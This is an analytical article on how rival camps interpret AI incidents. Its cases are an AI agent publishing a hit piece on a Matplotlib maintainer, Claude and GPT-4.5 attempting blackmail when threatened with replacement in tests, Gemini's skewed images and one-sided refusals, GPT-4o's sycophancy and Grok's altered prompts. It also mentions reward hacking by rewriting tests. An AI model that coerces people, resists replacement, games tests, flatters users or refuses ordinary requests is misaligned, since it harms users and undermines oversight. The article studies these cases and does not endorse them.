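# How Rival Camps Interpret AI Incidents

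## What a frame is and who interprets AI incidents

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, or behaves in a way its makers did not expect, people can usually agree on most of what happened and still disagree about what sort of event it was. Four camps do most of the arguing. AI ethics researchers study present harms such as discrimination. Catastrophic-risk advocates believe advanced AI could escape human control or kill very many people. Developers are the companies that train and release the models. Accelerationists want AI built faster and think most alarm about it is exaggerated. All four could accept a loose definition of an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did, though official definitions differ in what they include.

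A small case from February 2026 shows the pattern. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, rejected code from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on a platform called OpenClaw. It gathered material about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. The code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

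An AI ethics researcher might say that somebody exposed a volunteer to an unsupervised program and should be publicly named and held responsible. A catastrophic-risk advocate might say that a program tried to coerce a man who was in its way, though nobody had told it to. A developer might say that an experimental tool was released without an approval step, which the next version will have. An accelerationist might say that a bot wrote a rude blog post and the press sensationalized it.

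The ethics and catastrophic-risk sentences closely resemble published statements. Adam Schiavi, a bioethicist and critical-care doctor, warned in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) against "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by blaming the machine. He wants every agent to have a publicly named owner who can switch it off. Shambaugh, quoted by Willison (2026), described the episode as an AI trying to "bully its way into your software", and The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* treated it as a theoretical safety risk becoming real. The developer's and accelerationist's sentences are illustrations modelled on what people in those camps said about other cases. The closest account to a product-defect one came from Tom's Hardware, whose reporter connected the case to worries about agents running without the right security procedures.

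How much the unsettled facts matter depends on the interpretation. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Schiavi's argument holds in all three cases because each has a person to hold answerable. Shambaugh also thinks the distinction matters little to future victims, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. The catastrophic-risk interpretation depends much more on what happened, because if the operator ordered the attack, a person misused a compliant tool.

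### Four questions to ask of an interpretation

Communication researchers call a pattern of interpretation like these a frame. The standard definition comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*: to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular interpretation. He lists four functions, which turn easily into questions:

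1. What is the problem?
2. What caused it?
3. Who or what deserves the blame?
4. What should people do about it?

Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war. Journalists treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression, and endorsed American support for the other side. A single text need not answer all four questions. For example, a news story about a chatbot may name a problem and a villain but leave readers to supply the remedy. A camp's reading of an incident is the set of answers it gives about that incident.

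What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the description was in lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options came as deaths, only 22% chose the certain one. Something similar may have happened to Shambaugh. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, and Shambaugh noticed that this generally happened where people had followed a link straight to the agent's post. (His is an informal count by an interested party.)

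However, the disease experiment is an imperfect model for AI incidents, because its two descriptions are arithmetically identical and so neither can be wrong. People who interpret an AI incident make claims about its causes, such as whether an operator told the agent to attack, and some of those claims are false.

### What each camp fears, blames and wants

AI ethics researchers worry about bias in hiring, credit and policing, about privacy and misinformation, and about who bears the harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to systems of people and technology that encode old inequities and spread them at scale. Ethics researchers therefore blame the institutions that chose to build and deploy the system.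 Their remedies are legal accountability, regulation, and a say in the design for those affected. Many in this camp also regard talk of extinction as harmful in itself. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected critics' objections to two 2023 open letters on advanced AI, including that such warnings are speculative, divert attention from harms already under way, feed hype, and serve as a manoeuvre to avoid regulation.

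Catastrophic-risk advocates, who more often call their field AI safety, worry instead that machines could seize control. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on this side, outlines the argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that machines far better than humans at the skills needed to seize control are possible, perhaps soon, and that unless their makers take great care, these machines may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Almost any goal also gives a capable system reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it succeed. This is why the camp closely follows reports of models resisting shutdown, even when nobody is hurt. Its members tend to blame an unsolved technical problem and the competitive race around it. They want research on controlling AI and, increasingly, slower development.

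According to Häggström, accelerationists are mainly concerned that excessive caution and overregulation will block the benefits of AI. He counts the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun among them. In this frame, regulators, campaigners and excitable journalists are to blame, the remedy is to let companies proceed, and many incidents are moral panics, in which public alarm is out of proportion to the harm.

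Developers are harder to assign to a camp. A company with a product in use has reason to treat an incident as a defect with a specific cause and a fix, and to describe it that way in a post-mortem, its published account of what went wrong. But Häggström points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI while racing to build more powerful systems.

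Most of these positions appeared in responses to one laboratory test. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test scenario where it faced replacement. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented this as behaviour that researchers had warned about for years. Anthropic then tested models from several companies. Fortune (2025) quoted its researchers as saying that they had deliberately forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They still thought the consistency across companies pointed to a fundamental risk. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, disagreed in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, saying that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than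 200 times to get a headline and had left blackmail as the only logical result.

Anthropic and Sacks agree that the set-up closed off the alternatives. Sacks concludes that the result reveals nothing about scheming, while Anthropic concludes that the behaviour would be rarer outside the laboratory. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI focused instead on the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 produced before its extortion email, which weighed the risk of acting unethically against an "existential threat". The commentary argued that a court would call such reasoning "intent, not error" in a human. Critics concerned with accountability distrust this kind of vocabulary. A Brookings commentary on human-like terms for AI in general warned that they may undermine transparency about what systems are. Evidence from less contrived settings would do more to settle the matter than further argument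 about this one, which is partly why the Matplotlib case attracted attention.

### Different lists of incidents

People with different frames also keep different records. Someone looking for discrimination will collect benefit systems that wrongly accuse claimants and hiring tools that mark down women. Someone looking for unintended goals will collect the blackmail test and Häggström's examples of GPT-4 showing some competence at deception, one involving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) and the other insider trading. Häggström calls the GPT-4 examples isolated and relatively harmless. A company looking for defects will have a list of faults, most of them closed.

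Research methods widen the difference. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers rely on red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to make it fail, while ethics researchers audit systems for embedded bias. Red-teaming in a laboratory can uncover attempted blackmail, which an audit of a welfare office is unlikely to find, but it will not uncover a family's loss of benefits. Anyone who reads only one list will find that it supports its compiler's frame. The Matplotlib case is unusual because it could go on all three lists. It also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), under a heading that includes the word "allegedly".

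The definition of misalignment also affects how incidents are classified. In the narrow sense, misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The broad sense, which has spread over time, covers any behaviour that conflicts with what people want or value, including bias and censorship. A biased credit score is misalignment in the broad sense but usually not in the narrow one.

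Even the Matplotlib agent is a borderline case. Shambaugh calls its behaviour misaligned, but he concludes that it acted in line with the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" in the file that defined its personality. The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole. He cannot establish whether the combative lines came from the operator or from the agent, which could edit the file. Negligence looks like the better description if the operator wrote them, but the narrow sense fits rather well if the agent did.

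Reward hacking is a more specific fault, in which a system scores well on a task by means its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. A developer can treat this as a bug, a catastrophic-risk advocate can cite it as evidence of how goals go wrong, and both can be right. A warning shot is an incident with limited damage that people take as evidence that a much worse one is possible. Calling an incident a warning shot is already an interpretation, because it depends on a claim about events that have not happened.

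### Objections to the scheme of camps

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that the familiar division into ethics and alignment camps is a caricature that people risk making true by repeating it. Security professionals, regulators, open-source programmers and people outside rich countries fit neither camp, and many people hold views from both. Sætra and Danaher likewise call the two-way split arbitrary. Adding developers and accelerationists as two more camps helps somewhat, but the four camps still describe positions in an argument better than they describe people.

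Alliances between the camps also shift, and Häggström observes that every pairing of ethics, safety and accelerationism has had advocates. In a 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued together against two safety advocates. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against accelerationism. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism, arguing that both grew out of the same techno-optimist movements.

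Bristow and colleagues find real differences between the two sides behind the caricature. The main one is over how likely AI is to become uncontrollable, which leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. But both sides believe that technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues also object to calling a biased decision about someone's job or criminal record a "misalignment", which they suggest is a euphemism.

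The critics' most awkward point for catastrophic-risk advocates is that talk of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps it attract investors and recruits. Such talk can also steer regulators towards hypothetical systems and away from copyright or surveillance, and news organisations gain readers from it. Critics call criticism that accepts an industry's own claims about the power of its product "criti-hype", a term that Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits to Lee Vinsel. The charge is worth checking whenever a developer publicises its own model's alarming behaviour, but it does not show whether the alarm is justified, since a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. Häggström cites two preliminary studies that point against the related complaint that extinction talk takes attention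 away from ethics research, but he calls neither conclusive.

### How far apart the research fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve machine-learning, language-processing and specialist conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to narrow the set to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

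They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found 83.1% homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people of the same kind. Random pairing between the pure safety and pure ethics authors would give about half, so authors strongly prefer to write with their own side.

But the 83% figure covers fewer people than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone, and the three percentages are consistent if all links to mixed authors are excluded. For every 100 links within safety, there are then about 36 between safety and ethics and 77 within ethics, so 177 of 213 links, or 83%, stay within one group. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network. One ethics keyword in an otherwise pure safety record is enough to count as mixed, but a field in which half the regular authors have touched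 on both subjects is still less divided than the 83% figure suggests.

The claim that a few brokers hold the two fields together is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, but shuffling the field labels at random still gives 52.9%, so most of that concentration does not depend on which field authors belong to. In the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the results table counts authors. Co-authorship also doesn't capture links between people who read and cite each other but don't write together. A better sign of distance is the share of cross-field author pairs that a chain of five co-author links can connect. That share is 16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, a real but fairly modest gap.

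## Google Gemini's historical images, February 2024

In early February 2024 Google gave its chatbot Gemini the ability to draw people, then switched the feature off about three weeks later. In between, users on X asked Gemini for images of America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943. According to Thao Phan in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, the results showed almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations and other non-white people. One exception was a request for the King of England, which produced a middle-aged white man and an illustration of Charles III, alongside a young Black woman and a young Asian man.

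Gemini also refused some requests. The New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.* (2024) collected users' reports that Gemini refused to draw groups specified as white while drawing other races, and that it would show Lenin but not Hitler. After the pictures became news, people also tested its text responses. The Dispatch reported that Gemini declined to draft a job advertisement for an oil company and morally equated Hitler with the conservative activist Christopher Rufo.

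Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". His memo appears in Wired's *The AI Culture Wars Are Just Getting Started* (2024), which the AI Incident Database reprints under a heading about harm to Google's reputation.

### How the pictures came about

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the official explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He said Google had wanted neither the Viking pictures nor the refusals, and he attributed them to separate faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. On his account, this tuning produced the Viking pictures because it "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".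 The refusals occurred because the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive.

The tuning was a response to a real defect in image generators, which reproduce the skew of the web pictures they learn from. Phan cites a finding that DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image generator, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". OpenAI responded by quietly adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' prompts, a technique called prompt transformation.

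Raghavan did not say whether Gemini did the same. The most detailed claim that it did comes from Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, who relied on anonymous people close to the project. They described the process roughly as follows:

1. A user asks Gemini for a picture, and Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites it. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a set of requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on.
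3. The image model checks the rewritten requests against safety rules, draws the pictures, and checks them again.

Google had trained the rewriting model, they said, on examples that another language model generated from a pages-long diversity "preamble".

The Dispatch printed what it took to be the hidden instruction, which told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so" and not to reveal the guidelines, but it said only that the system "seems" to insert such text. Phan thought the pictures strongly suggested prompt transformation but said that outsiders could not be certain. Wired attributed the behaviour to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected examples. Both accounts may describe the same component, because Solana's sources also said that Google had fine-tuned the rewriting model. Some kind of hidden rewriting is therefore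 likely, but the only evidence for the three-model design is one hostile article with unnamed sources.

An experiment shows that rewriting of this kind can spoil historical pictures without anyone intending it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, assembled 756 cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants and the races or genders that belonged in the picture. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, first plainly and then with a short phrase asking for diversity. A classifier then labelled the faces. DALL-E 3's accuracy about which of seven racial groups belonged in the scene fell from 64.9% to between 56% and 57%, depending on the phrase. Stable Diffusion lost less. (The gender results look less dependable, since one row of figures is identical for the two models.)

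Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because it had already stopped drawing people. The drop in accuracy they found, about eight points, was also much milder than what the screenshots showed. Google's instruction was probably far more forceful than theirs, and users probably posted mostly failures. They also tried having a language model look up the relevant history on Wikipedia before the picture was drawn. This raised accuracy to about 69%, higher than with no diversity phrase at all, so a developer did not have to give up historical accuracy to get diverse images.

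### Five readings of the same pictures

AI ethics researchers mostly approved of Google's aim but not its method. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in Time that ethics work starts by listing the ways people will foreseeably use a product. Generating historical pictures is an obvious one. She thought Google had foreseen the embarrassment of showing too many white faces and had probably added a component to show darker skin, but had then applied it to every request alike. She guessed that the people best able to spot the problem had too little power, and she wants companies to give them more.

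Solana's sources complicate that guess. They said Google's Responsible AI team championed the diversity system, and one estimated that it took up half of the project's engineering hours. If so, ethics staff had plenty of influence. Mitchell could answer that Google spent those hours on the wrong task, which would fit the pictures well.

Phan shares the diagnosis but focuses more on the reaction. She argues that fixes like prompt transformation are brittle, and that companies use them because retraining a model on better data is often impractical. She attributes talk of a woke conspiracy to a "paranoid whiteness" that leads people to look for evidence of their own victimhood, even in obviously fake pictures. That may describe some of the commentators. But if she is right about the likely mechanism, someone at Google did decide to secretly add racial terms to users' requests, and the commentators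 were right to suspect it.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told Wired that this was an "abject product failure". He was amazed that Google had apparently never tried to generate a historical person before launch. Wired suggested that Google had rushed to catch up with ChatGPT. This reading doesn't rely on anyone's political motives, and Raghavan's account supports most of it. Its weak point is the assumption that Google didn't test for the problem. According to Solana's sources, the team had heard warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. If so, testing had caught the problem and managers ignored it, so more testing would not have helped.

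Musk and conservative commentators rejected the idea of a malfunction. Musk called Gemini "super racist and sexist". The conservative site Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024) argued that Gemini had done exactly what Google wanted, and quoted Shaun Maguire, a former Google employee, who attributed the pictures to the company's culture. Mind Matters (2024) repeated a remark by an unnamed former researcher at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, that the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who says he avoids culture-war subjects, wrote in Stratechery that he could understand the adjustment for imaginary scenes, but that applying it to actual history reminded him of the falsified records in Orwell's *1984*.

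These critics have a good case on the refusals and the concealment, but a weaker one on motive. The former researcher's remark is true of any product that people have tuned, even badly. Solana accuses the press of hiding "overt anti-white racism", but even he concludes that the ideology is a symptom of a larger problem, which is that nobody at Google is in charge.

Google's first interpretation was the mildest. Before the pause, its product director Jack Krawczyk wrote on X that Gemini was producing inaccuracies in some historical pictures, that the company took representation seriously, and that it would tune further for historical contexts. His full statement, printed by VentureBeat, ends, "This is part of the alignment process - iteration on feedback." Developers do adjust models this way, but Google soon treated this case as more serious. It withdrew the feature, which companies don't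 usually do for routine tuning, and Raghavan apologized for results that were "embarrassing and wrong".

Krawczyk's use of "alignment" also invited a more worried interpretation, that a leading developer either could not make its model do what users wanted or chose not to. The Dispatch separated two often confused questions: how to make a model follow human values, and whose values those should be. It blamed the text answers mainly on a training method in which human reviewers rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Reviewers with progressive views could tilt a model without anyone specifying its answers about Rufo. The Dispatch could not tell whether the tilt was an accident of this training or a choice, but found deliberate engineering more plausible for the pictures.

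Paul Christiano, who used to work on aligning language models at OpenAI, told Wired that Google may have trained the model quickly and checked it too little. He added that aligning a model always involves judgement calls that some people will reject, and that these will matter more as models make more important decisions. This is the catastrophic-risk concern in a mild form. Whether Google missed its target or hit a badly chosen one, an ordinary request was enough to expose the problem, and the same mistake in a more powerful system could do more than embarrass its maker. (Whether bias or censorship should count as misalignment at all is a separate dispute.)

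Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, drew an accelerationist lesson, citing Gemini's refusal to depict a man in Tiananmen Square in 1989 as evidence for open models, which users can adjust themselves. VentureBeat objected that such models also make it easier to produce deepfakes.

### Deliberate design or side effect?

People who argued over whether Google did this "on purpose" were often arguing about different claims. Google did mean Gemini to vary race and sex when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog, and Raghavan and Krawczyk both defended that. People dispute whether Google wanted the same variety in historical scenes, and whether it knew about the errors and launched anyway.

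The images of German soldiers are the best evidence that the historical errors were unintended. A company that wanted to flatter minorities would probably not draw them as Nazis, but a rule that adds ethnicities to every picture of people would do so automatically. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* notes that Meta's Imagine tool also produced Black founding fathers. A shared technique is enough to explain why both companies' tools made these errors, though a critic could reply that the companies share the same politics.

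The refusals are harder to excuse. The instruction in The Dispatch applies only when the user "forgot" to specify ethnicity, so it does not explain why Gemini refused requests for a white family. Excessive caution, the second fault Raghavan named, explains refusals in general, but general caution should have blocked requests for Black families about as often. Perhaps the model had learned to associate requests for white people with white-supremacist material. That would still be an accident, though one that resulted from decisions about what to treat as dangerous. The text answers need another explanation, because a component that rewrites image prompts cannot affect them.

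Three kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- **The full instruction or preamble.** An exception for historical scenes that failed to work would point to a bug. An explicit order to diversify history would vindicate Musk.
- **Refusal rates for matched prompts.** These are requests identical except for the race named. Screenshots can't supply the rates, because people post the striking cases.
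- **Test results from before the launch, with a record of who saw them.** These would confirm or refute Solana's sources.

Raghavan's statement contains none of this. Based on public information, the historical pictures look like an unintended result of a deliberate policy, and the one-sided refusals remain poorly explained. Blame depends mostly on whether the prior warnings were real. If they were, "side effect" still accurately describes how the pictures came about, but it is not much of a defence.

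### The "woke AI" order

The censorship reading became federal policy seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order describes, without naming Gemini, a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The stated cause is training "to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". Two further examples closely match the complaints of 2024: a refusal to celebrate white people's achievements, and an answer that put avoiding misgendering above preventing a nuclear apocalypse.

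The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating responses in favour of dogmas such as DEI. It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

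It is unclear how these rules would have applied to Gemini. If Raghavan is right that nobody intended the Viking pictures, the ban on intentional encoding would not cover them, and the government would have to rely on the historical accuracy requirement. The ban would apply more clearly to the hidden rewriting, because users could not see it. But a vendor can satisfy the disclosure part of the neutrality principle by publishing its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. Google might have met that part by printing its diversity instruction in the documentation, without changing the pictures.

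Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance for agencies in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. For riskier uses, they can also request system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matched prompts on political topics. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years. Agencies need only apply it to image generators, the product that started the controversy, "where practicable".

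Lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted that the guidance prohibits no particular model (*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). Merve Hickok supported the aim of unbiased systems but objected that vendors assess themselves and that agencies need to amend existing contracts only as far as practicable (*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, 2026). Her main example of uneven enforcement was Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Her organization and others had complained to the budget office about Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust-denial talking points. She wrote that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use.

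Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms of varying strictness. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, introduced a mandatory clause that also binds subcontractors. The clause requires bias testing before deployment and allows the department to end a contract for non-compliance. For now, it does not apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

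Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) recounts that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause in March 2026, shortly after the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A coalition including the privacy group EPIC called the requirement technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

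The final clause is much softer. It took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). K. Sophie Will reports in *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that GSA cut the list of principles and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist quoted in the headline, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose content they disliked.

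The Pentagon followed on 20 October with its own contract templates. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department must comply with the White House directives, but that each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of the system it is buying.

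## Developers' explanations of ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's extremism

Google apologized for Gemini's pictures without publishing the instruction behind them. In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic explained their chatbots' failures in more detail, usually enough to show which part of the system had changed. That part could be the system prompt, the ordinary software that delivers prompts and runs the model, or the training, which sets the model's internal numbers. The remedy depends on which part changed, because a company can delete a sentence from a prompt in minutes but has to retrain the model to change what it has learned.

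### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Almost immediately, users complained about its sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with people at the expense of truth or their interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recount that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

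The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The programmer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but he compared its successor of 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The longer post describes a stage of training called reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

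1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses.
2. Several reward signals rate each response. They cover whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.
3. Training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, so the weight of each signal shapes the finished model.

The April update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

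Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval gets 40% of the weight, the candid answer totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever approval has more than a third of the weight, even though the candid answer scores higher on the main signal and nobody intends to reward flattery.

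OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report that OpenAI, in its internal investigation, also blamed the weight given to conversations that users liked.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

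OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model could easily pass them and still praise a bad business plan.

The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures closely resemble the feedback rewarded in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on them whether or not it had improved. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily.

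Only one check, an informal one, found a possible problem. Before each launch, OpenAI's experts chat with the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it did reach the people deciding, they overruled a specific warning, which is more serious than missing a vague one.

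OpenAI described the restored version, GG, as "more balanced". It was more balanced than HH, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG predated the new thumbs signal, which complicates the official explanation. The signal probably made the flattery worse, but something else had already produced a good deal of it.

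### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a dog show with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that the change came at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

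The technical part of this explanation is convincing. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had noticed that Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer. Chatbot answers normally vary more than that. Two computer scientists also told 404 Media that editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output.

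But calling the change "unauthorized" doesn't explain why the employee made it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that xAI did not say who had made the change, and that Musk often posts similar claims about South Africa himself. In February, users had already found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a recruit from OpenAI who had not absorbed the company's culture, and denied that Musk was involved. None of this proves that Musk ordered either change, but it does suggest that, more than once, a single employee could change what a widely used chatbot said about politics.

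In one post, the investor Paul Graham said that the behaviour looked like the result of a buggy patch, and that it would be really bad if the people who control widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly".

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's explanation described a kind of sycophancy. He said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

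xAI followed with an apology and a more technical account. It blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it called independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, this code had added a block of outdated instructions to what Grok received. xAI said it ran ablations, which means removing instructions to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three of them. Willison (2025) reproduces them: Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

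The damage came from the text, which a fault in the code had delivered. Calling the code "deprecated" omits that someone at xAI had written that text for Grok and that the company had presumably used it before retiring it.

xAI had also given Grok similar instructions in its public prompt. Over the preceding holiday weekend, Czopek reports, the company had added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It removed the line on the day of the antisemitic posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The removal suggests that xAI suspected this line, yet it blamed different lines in its post-mortem. Both the public line and those lines may have contributed, but xAI gave only its conclusions, not the ablation results that could show how much each did.

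People found the public line quickly, partly because xAI had begun publishing its prompts, as it promised in May. The July fault also showed a limit of publishing prompts, since other software can add instructions that do not appear in the published text.

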